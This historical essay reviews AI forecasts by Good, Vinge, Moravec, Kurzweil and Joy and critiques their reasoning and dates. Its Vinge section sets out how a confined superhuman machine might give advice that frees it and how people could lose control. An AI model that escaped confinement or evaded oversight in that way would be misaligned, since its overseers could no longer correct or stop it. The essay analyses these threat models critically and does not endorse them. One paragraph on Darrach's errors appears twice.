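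The program agreed with the banker 84% of the time, but with only 25 cases, its long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. This 95% confidence interval assumes that the cases were independent and typical of his work. The agreement is also less impressive if the program had few stocks to choose from, since matching a banker's pick from a list of five is much easier than matching it from a list of five hundred. The banker's approval of the other four choices is weak evidence, because people often accept a reasonable suggestion they would not have thought of themselves.

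A match also does not show that the choices were good, since a perfect copy of a bad investor would lose as much money as he did. To find out whether the program invested well, someone would have to compare its returns with the banker's and the market's over several years. The 25 cases also could not show how the program would behave in a crash unlike anything in the banker's experience, the kind of situation that worried Neisser.

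Going from picking shares to running a whole economy is an even larger step. Clarkson could copy a banker who repeatedly made similar choices, but nobody has run a national economy or directed a nuclear war often enough to provide the right answers for a program to match. Nobody delegated decisions to the program in the tests either, since its task was to predict what the banker would choose.

### How far to trust the Life article

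Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt Darrach's reporting. Minsky denied the three-to-eight-year quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made up the quotation.

Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, had a similar complaint. Darrach described following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a ramp up to a platform, roll up the ramp and shove a block off. According to Raphael, the team was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. He also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

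Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel around the moon for months without further directions and lay planks over crevices. According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor.

Darrach made other plain errors, such as misspelling the robot's name throughout and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel around the moon for months without further directions and lay planks over crevices. According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor.

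No recording settles what Minsky said, but his other forecasts somewhat support his denial. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. These forecasts and the thirty years he gave in *Fortune* all put the achievement decades away, so he would have had to shorten his estimate sharply to expect it by 1978.

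Minsky's later recollections are weaker evidence of what he thought at the time, because by then he knew how things had turned out. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled telling the film director Stanley Kubrick that the computers of 2001 would have very good voices but probably would not understand much of what they said. He also claimed to have agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981.

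Counting "three to eight years" as Minsky's forecast would therefore be unfair, although the forecasts he did not dispute were also optimistic. The "15 years" came from researchers whom Darrach did not name, and it was probably not the usual view in the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50.

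Minsky disputed more than the dates, so Darrach's quotations about switching computers off are also in doubt. Readers can still check the reasoning about dependence for themselves, whoever first said it, whereas a date given without reasons is only as credible as the person who gave it.

### The missed dates and the growing dependence

No machine had the general intelligence of an average person by 1978 or by 1985. The smaller forecasts in the two articles also came too early. Darrach thought a chess program would probably "master the masters" in four or five years, but no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Samuel expected that in about twenty years business people would discuss their tasks with computers almost as they did with other employees. They do this now but could not in 1984.

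Dependence on computers grew anyway, and Darrach was right that people could become unable to do without machines much less intelligent than themselves. His list of telephones, power, airlines, mail, food and government offices would need few changes today. Organisations came to rely on computers for all of these long before any computer could tell a joke or play office politics. When an airport's check-in system fails, it causes a small version of the disruption he described.

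His forecasts about policy have not come true in the same way. No government has given computers nearly complete control of its economy, and diplomats have not let simulations of foreign states replace their judgement. Armies have delegated some decisions to machines, but these are mostly much narrower than planning a war. Since Darrach wrote only that such things would happen "gradually" or "in time", nobody can say that he was wrong. If he had predicted that by 2000 a formula would set American interest rates and no official could overrule it, he would have been wrong, because a committee of people still sets them.

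## Machines that design better machines: Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993

The argument from dependence in *Life* assumed only that people would rely on computers too heavily to switch them off. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, argued that once a machine was clever enough to take over the design of machines, its successors would soon be far more intelligent than people. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that this would happen within a range of years ending in 2030.

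### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in one short paragraph. It has six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
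4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.
6. This holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In a December 1958 lecture at IBM, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), Good had already imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could work on its own replacement. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how people might build such a machine. They would start with one that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money they could probably match a human baby, and for a little more they could match the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a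 larger and much more economical one. Good used "explosive" development to mean progress far faster than any science had ever made.

Good also answered a joke that B. V. Bowden had made on British television in 1962. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for this figure, and much of his argument depends on such guesses about how much extra intelligence a given effort will produce.

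### The premise about returns

The third step is fairly plausible. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer could probably improve on it. But that is only one improvement, and an explosion requires improvements to keep coming without slowing down. Each gain in design ability must therefore make the next gain at least as easy. Good did not state or defend this premise.

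Suppose a machine takes 12 months to design a successor with twice its ability, and a machine with twice the ability does research twice as fast. The time for the next doubling then depends on how much research it requires. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has an agreed unit for design ability.)

| Research needed for each further doubling | Months taken by the first five doublings | Time to reach 32 times the original ability |
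|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | Just under 2 years |
| Twice as much as for the last one | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| Four times as much as for the last one | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

In the first row, growth accelerates so sharply that any number of doublings would fit into two years. That cannot happen, so some physical limit would have to end the process. In the second row, the machines double their ability every year. In the third row, the percentage growth falls, and the machines gain no more ability in the thirty-first year than in the first.

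More generally, let each doubling of ability multiply the speed of research by *s* and the research needed for the next doubling by *d*. Each doubling then takes *d/s* times as long as the one before. Good assumes that *d* is no larger than *s*. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not establish this, because it only compares the machine with people, while *d* depends on how hard the remaining problems are.

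### Whether research gets harder too fast

The main objection is that research may get harder at least as fast as the researchers improve, because people tend to solve the easier problems in a field first. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 essay raised a version of this objection. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. His example was psychical research, which is a weak example because decades of failure there may only mean that there is nothing to find.

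Good raised a related doubt in a footnote. He wrote that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have organisational problems it could not overcome, just as a business or a country can be too large. But he thought other factors, such as the weight of a larger head, better explained why people are not more intelligent.

One reply is that the history of science shows only that problems get harder while human brains stay much the same. Scientists have added colleagues and better instruments, but they have never been able to double their own intelligence and see how much faster they worked. Slowing progress in a field therefore suggests that *d* is greater than 1, but does not show that it is greater than *s*.

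The second row of the table also shows that the objection protects people's lead only if the difficulty of research grows faster than the machines' ability. If the two grow at the same rate, the machines still double their ability every year and are about a thousand times better after ten years.

The reply is weaker if research involves much besides thinking. A machine that designs a chip in a minute still has to wait for a factory to make it. If experiments, factories and human approvals take a tenth of a project's time, removing the rest makes the project only ten times faster. The speed of research would then rise less and less with each doubling of ability, and *s* would fall towards 1. Machines would therefore have to take over or speed up nearly every part of the work to cause an explosion.

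However, the process could begin before any machine meets Good's definition, because a program can be very good at AI research without being good at other intellectual work, such as writing poetry. AI companies already use their systems to help build the next ones, and the shortest current forecasts rely on measurements of how much this helps. These measurements may eventually show which row of the table is most accurate, at least for the early doublings.

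### The docile machine

Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the machine to give people a good chance of surviving indefinitely and perhaps to solve the problems that "microbes and men" had created. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because people might become redundant.

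Good took it for granted that people would delegate to machines. In the 1959 paper he expected them to hand over all the problems of science and technology and to stop needing to work. The outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the 1962 essay, machines also make political and economic suggestions, which Good thought would be effective if they were sensible and came from sufficiently impressive boxes. Johnson and Kobler feared this kind of deference in the same year, but Good seems to have welcomed it. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, and thought that an American and a Russian machine might decide to merge.

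Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it is harder to meet than it first appears. The machine's advice could be very useful if it were already docile, but otherwise people would have no reason to trust it. They would therefore need a way to make the machine docile, or at least to check that it was, before asking for its help.

The machine's successors would have to be docile too. Suppose each machine has a 99% chance (an invented figure) of giving the machine it designs the aim of serving people, and that a lost aim never returns. The chance that the aim survives 50 generations is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60%. People could correct mistakes between generations, but a faster explosion would give them less time to do so.

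### Good's changing dates

Good gave at least four forecasts in about eleven years:

| Year | What he predicted | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if people build one within 100 years | About 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | By the end of 2000 |
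| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 1984 to 2004 |

The 1970 date comes from Muehlhauser, who quotes it from Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*. In the abstract of that paper, Good also proposes an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

All these dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Between 1959 and 1970, the middle of Good's range moved from 1979 to 1994. However, the forecasts were not all about the same event, since a "really useful" brain could be much less capable than an ultraintelligent one.

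In 1959 Good thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that people would build an artificial brain within a century, and his forecast of when a useful one would arrive applied only if they did. If he put the chance of their building one at 60% and was then 80% sure of his range, he would have given only a 48% chance to a useful brain between 1972 and 1989. Quoting the 20 years without the condition makes him sound more confident than he was. His 1965 forecast was also compatible with nearly a 50% chance of failure, so its failure is only modest evidence against his judgement.

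Good based his dates on rough estimates of the brain's size and the speed of future electronics. In 1962 he estimated that the cerebral cortex had some 10 billion neurons, and he expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. Nobody knew how to wire such components into a mind, but he hoped that a large, partly random network could learn most of what it needed through reward and punishment.

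Good was much better at predicting the kind of machine than the date. In 1965 he expected a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once, that would learn through reinforcement and be very good with language. Today's language models fit this description, though they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the neurons. In 1962 he had also described what machines would do if their intelligence hit a ceiling. They would search for information, translate, and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would look uninspired when judged by the standards of gifted humans. Many readers of AI-written poetry would recognise this description, but that doesn't show that a ceiling exists, and Good thought it more likely than not that there was none.

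Good was wrong to expect that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the size needed for an intelligence explosion. He therefore concluded in 1959 that the change would be very sudden, and hoped that work on ordinary computers would give people longer to adapt. Programs far less capable than people have been useful for decades, so people have had much more warning than he feared.

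### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he later listed as his first attempt at the idea in print. In its opening lines, he wrote that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding, but he gave no more specific date.

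Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He made the prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium sponsored by NASA. A slightly changed version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*.

A colleague had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. To avoid a date that moved forward with the calendar, he added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it:

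- Computers become awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- People become so closely connected to computers that they can reasonably count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, as other forecasters of the period did. He expected the software to be difficult, so he thought self-aware machines would probably not appear until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

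Only the first route clearly ends with machines deciding in place of people. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a superhuman machine from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wanted tournaments for teams of people and chess computers, and decision support systems in which the user guides the program, because he thought existing systems were too much like oracles. He had hoped amplification would be a safer path, but ended up unsure. Amplifying some individuals could create a "rather sinister elite", and amplified people would keep their evolved taste for deadly competition.

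### Why Vinge expected people to lose control

Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine, in Vinge's view, would not be a tool of humans any more than humans are tools of rabbits. His criticism was a little unfair to Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1959. The comparison is also imperfect, because rabbits did not design humans and had no chance to choose humans' goals.

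Vinge's main argument was about speed. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought superhuman minds would be a similar leap beyond people. Changes that people had expected to take a million years might happen within a century, and the decisive ones might take months or days. Human institutions would then be too slow to steer events, even if nobody had deliberately given up control.

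He considered three ways in which people might keep control and rejected each of them.

Vinge argued that if governments banned the research, they would only ensure that somebody else made the advances first, because every advance in automation brings such great economic, military and even artistic advantages. This is a serious objection to a ban by one country alone, but a weaker one to an agreement between all the leading countries if each can check that the others are complying. Vinge did not discuss how such checks might work.

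The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people confine the machine and examine its advice before using it. Vinge objected by asking his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would also set him free. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for his masters. But extra time to think would not give him unlimited information about the outside world, and the masters could accept only advice they were able to check, such as a mathematical proof. They would be safer but would get much less use out of him. Vinge's argument therefore works best against masters who want to act on nearly everything the prisoner tells them.

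Finally, designers could build rules into the machine itself. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, so competitors would prefer more dangerous versions. His argument assumes that safety always makes a machine less capable. A bank might well pay more for software that reliably follows its instructions, just as Burck expected businesses to avoid machines with bad judgement. But competitors could still prefer an unsafe machine if it earned more money for years before doing any harm.

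Vinge explains in his first objection why people might keep building such machines, and in the other two he describes an active loss of control. He still thought people had some freedom to choose the starting conditions, even if they could not tell which choices would help.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The thirty-year period that began with Vinge's talk ended in March 2023. He had written that superhuman intelligence would be created in that time, but no machine was by then superhuman in the general sense he had in mind, and the human era had not ended. His prediction that the "means" to create such an intelligence would exist leaves some room for argument, because somebody could claim that the necessary computers existed in 2023 even though nobody knew what to run on them.

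Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 still has four years to run. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) stood by that range and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. He gave no probability, so even if 2030 passes without a singularity, nobody will be able to calculate how inaccurate his forecast was.

The larger problem is deciding what would count as superhuman intelligence. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. On a loose reading of his third route, superhuman intelligence therefore existed before he made the forecast. Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. The systems of 2026 outperform people at many tasks but do not meet that definition.

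Some people already claim that the singularity has arrived, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in July 2026. But Altman described continuing exponential growth without a single tipping point, while Vinge meant an abrupt break after which humans would no longer direct their own affairs. People still run governments and AI companies, and they can still decide to stop training a model. If that remains true at the end of 2030, Vinge will have been wrong about the end of the human era, however capable the machines are by then.

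## Computing power extrapolated to 2030: Moravec, Kurzweil and Wired magazine

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the hardware trend behind Vinge's forecast to calculate when a $1,000 computer could match the brain's computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated how much computing the brain does and extrapolated the falling price of computing. He expected home computers to reach that level before 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a similar date, and in April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy used both men's forecasts in *Wired* magazine to warn that people might not survive their own technology.

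### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

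100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

Matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching all of it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

This figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that very efficient programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Someone would still have to write those programs or find a way for machines to learn them.

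Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against the chess computer Deep Blue, which played roughly as well as Garry Kasparov with the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain's capacity were really 3 billion MIPS, one could just as easily say that Kasparov used a thousandth of it.

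The journal also printed *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), in which Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's total might be ten to a hundred times too small. But a smaller ratio lowers the total, so this argument suggests that Moravec's figure was too large. Sandberg's second estimate does support his conclusion. He counted the signals that pass between columns of cells in the brain's cortex, allowed one instruction for each, and got 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the result of the computation matters, and that the number of signals needed to produce it can vary enormously.

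Moravec's own estimate had also risen a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he began in the 1970s with 1 trillion operations per second, based on the number of switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

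### Turning the estimate into a year

To get a date, a forecaster needs the speed of an affordable computer today, the speed required, and the time that computers take to double in speed for the same price:

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(required speed ÷ starting speed)

In "Power and Presence", a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997, so they had to become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings. He found that the doubling time had fallen from two years in the 1950s through the 1970s to 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the late 1990s.

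The table applies the formula to each of these doubling times, and to brain estimates ten and a thousand times higher than Moravec's.

| Doubling time | 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | Ten times more | A thousand times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2017 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 18 months | 2027 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 2 years | 2037 | 2044 | 2057 |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate adds only 3.3 doublings, and a thousandfold error adds ten, so Moravec could be badly wrong about the brain and still miss the date by only a decade or two. The doubling time matters at least as much. If computers double in speed every two years instead of every year, his estimate gives 2037 instead of 2017.

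Moravec's forecast of 100 million MIPS by 2030 required computers to double in speed about every 20 months. He thought they were then doubling every 12 months, so his date was more cautious than that trend implied. He considered the argument that miniaturisation was about to hit physical limits, but engineers had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, and chips had then improved even faster.

His earlier dates had depended more on funding. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could link a million chips and match the brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. Nobody paid for either project. In the mid-1980s he began estimating when a $10,000 computer would be fast enough, and arrived at 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s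 he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the computer's price to $1,000, but his date was still about 2030 because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

### Whether computing power sets the pace

Hardware forecasts can predict when human-level AI will arrive only if hardware is what holds researchers back. Moravec believed it was, and used this to explain the field's disappointments since the 1950s. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought cheaper and cheaper machines. Laboratories that had used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s were using $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. On Moravec's scale, they were trying to produce human intelligence with the computing power of an insect's brain. After 1990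 their computers improved quickly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that these examples were not typical. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those problems needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was that their programs contained too little knowledge. Faster computers might do little for those problems, even if they helped a lot with speech.

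Hanson also asked whether the field should dismiss most of its researchers and spend their salaries on computers for the rest. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have fast enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million a year each for computing would have them in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He was conceding that progress also depended on how many experiments people could try, which a graph of computing power does not show.

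Another critic, Włodzisław Duch, recalled that the Fifth Generation, an earlier AI project, had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines could make per second and had achieved little. He thought a machine needed the right structure as well as speed. Moravec replied that most AI researchers still underestimated scale. He said that a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, while the computers of earlier decades were a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain.

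### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that AI would reach human level by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted the singularity for 2045. According to Losey's review *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

He has also defended these dates in interviews. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said that a machine would probably pass the Turing test somewhat before 2029, but he did not change his 2045 date. To pass the test, a machine must converse so well that judges mistake it for a person. TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a write-up of a podcast about the 2024 book, also reports that he kept to 2029. In another podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he disagreed with Elon Musk's date of 2026 because "we really won't be convinced"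 by then. It is harder to check a forecast of when people will be convinced than one of when a machine will pass a specified test.

Kurzweil's singularity also differs from Vinge's because Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. If a banker's brain were partly a computer, it would be hard to say whether a person or a machine had approved a loan. His 2045 forecast is therefore only loosely a forecast that machines will replace human decision-makers.

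The similar dates give one another little independent support. *Exponential Growth of Computing*, a chart on the website of Kurzweil's 2005 book, lists Moravec's data among its sources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same general method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware and argued for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. If hardware turns out to be a poor guide to AI, all three will have been wrong for the same reason.

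### How volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil filled *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with predictions for particular years, which let others check them. Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied the 95 AI timelines, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports results from nine volunteers and a separate group recruited through the website Youtopia. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

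| Rating | 2009, nine volunteers | 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 2019, 34 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |
| Impossible to decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |

Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 much higher. By one of his counts, 102 of 108 were right (94%), and by another, 127 of 147 (86%).

Part of the disagreement may come from how each scorer divided the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, although the second said only that most local roads would stay as they were. Vague words such as "common" also allow a generous reading, and Kurzweil had a reason to read his own predictions that way. Many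 of the predictions also depend on one another, so a single mistake about the speed of computers could make several false.

It is hard to judge Kurzweil's skill from the percentages without knowing how difficult the predictions were. All the volunteers agreed that five predictions for 2019 were false. These concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil also correctly predicted that people would use strong encryption and still worry about databases that recorded nearly everything they did, which was much less obvious in 1999.

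Kurzweil's record on hardware is the most relevant to this method of forecasting. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 to perform 20 million billion calculations per second, which was his estimate for the human brain and is 200 times Moravec's. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple desktop that could perform 11 trillion, in a version costing more than $10,000. The desktop was about 1,800 times too slow, a gap of about 11 doublings. Kurzweil's computer would arrive in 2030 if speed doubles every year, or in 2041 if it doubles every two years. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because specialised chips were already faster at some kinds of arithmetic.

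A reader commenting on Armstrong's results in 2020 thought Kurzweil had predicted software better than hardware. Kurzweil had predicted wide use of neural networks and translation software for conversation, but also chips made of carbon nanotubes, which had not replaced silicon. If the reader was right, Kurzweil was worse at predicting hardware, on which he based his dates, than at predicting how people would use it.

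### Joy's essay and the drift into dependence

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read part of Kurzweil's book before it came out. A passage about dependence on machines troubled him, and he then discovered that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but thought the passage's argument deserved an answer.

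Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that can do everything better than people, and considers what happens if the machines then make their own decisions. He does not claim that people would deliberately give up power or that machines would seize it. His argument is that people would drift:

1. Society and its problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
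2. People let machines make more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. People then depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
5. The machines are therefore in effective control.

This resembles the argument from dependence in *Life*, but it doesn't require people to make a mistake. By the time people hand over each decision, the machines really do make it better, so competition would encourage delegation, whereas Burck had expected competition to discourage it.

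The third step is the hardest to establish. A bank that first used software for work its officers could also do, such as approving loans to bakeries, might later use it to change thousands of interest rates every minute in response to other banks' software. No officer could do that, but the bank might still choose a slower system that its staff understood, or regulators might require one. Kaczynski doesn't explain why they wouldn't, though competition between banks or countries could be a reason.

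He also goes too far in claiming that people would have to accept all the machines' decisions. People who cannot switch a system off may still be able to correct parts of it, which is also a problem for the argument in *Life*. His argument is more convincing as a description of how people might lose many important choices, a process some researchers now call gradual disempowerment.

Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. Ordinary people might control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite would control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might kill everyone else, or look after them like domestic animals. So even if some people could still correct the machines, most might have no say in what the machines did.

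The passage contains no date, but Joy's essay gives one for its starting assumption. He had believed that chips would stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Then physicists persuaded him that molecular electronics, which would use single molecules as circuit parts, could keep the trend going for another 30 years. He concluded that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which works out to 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. Joy expected molecular electronics to become a lucrative industry within a decade. It did not, but computing on silicon chips kept getting cheaper.

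Even if Joy was right about 2030, his forecast covered only the computers needed for the machines Kaczynski described. Joy admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and that decades of struggling with unreliable software had taught him that people overestimate their design abilities. This is a reason to doubt that the machines will arrive on time, but Joy took it mainly as a reason to fear that they would not work as intended.

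Most of the essay is about a different danger. Joy feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person might cause enormous destruction. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by international treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He recognised that inspectors would find it harder to enforce such an agreement for technologies with so many commercial uses.

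### Replies to Joy

Before he wrote the essay, Joy put his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis, talking about Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots, answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That answer would not be reassuring as a reply to Kaczynski, because the drift argument describes people getting used to each small change.

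John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published a fuller reply within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision because he considered technology in isolation from society. They pointed out that futurists in the 1950s had expected every house to have its own small nuclear power plant. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of damaged reactors then greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them. Brown and Duguid also argued that a warning like Joy's can prompt people to act and so help prevent what it predicts.

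They also argued that robots posed little threat because they could not learn in any significant way. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old. That was a reasonable judgement in 2000, but it looks wrong now. Today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of text and can hold long conversations on almost any subject.

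The argument about society applies even to intelligent robots, because voters, courts and customers can refuse to delegate a decision however good the machine is. But the nuclear example suggests that social forces may stop machines that cause visible harm more easily than machines that people find useful. People near a damaged reactor know that something has gone wrong and whom to blame. A bank customer who gets a fair answer in four seconds has nothing to protest about, and in Kaczynski's scenario most people are in her position until it is too late.

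### What computing power did and did not predict

Moravec's forecast of cheap hardware was roughly right. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for home computers that costs about $1,600 and performs around 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, close to Moravec's figure of 100 trillion. The comparison is loose, because the card reaches this speed only on work that splits into many parallel parts.

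Moravec was also right that AI researchers had underestimated how much computing power they would need. He expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from large collections of examples, after which companies would copy the results into many smaller machines. AI companies now do much the same, but the learning takes far more computing than his estimate of the brain might suggest. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A computer running at Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 trillion operations per second, would need about 3,200 years to do that much work, and a factory computer 1,000 times as fast would still need about three years.

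Companies have trained models beyond that threshold because they were willing to spend far more than Moravec expected. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. David Villa, another commenter on the 1998 article, objected that such a machine might be worth the money if it could design better and cheaper ones. A billion dollars buys a million times as much computing as $1,000. That is about 20 doublings, so the larger budget brings the date forward by 30 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. A forecast based on the price of a home computer is therefore little help in predicting what the richest companies can build.

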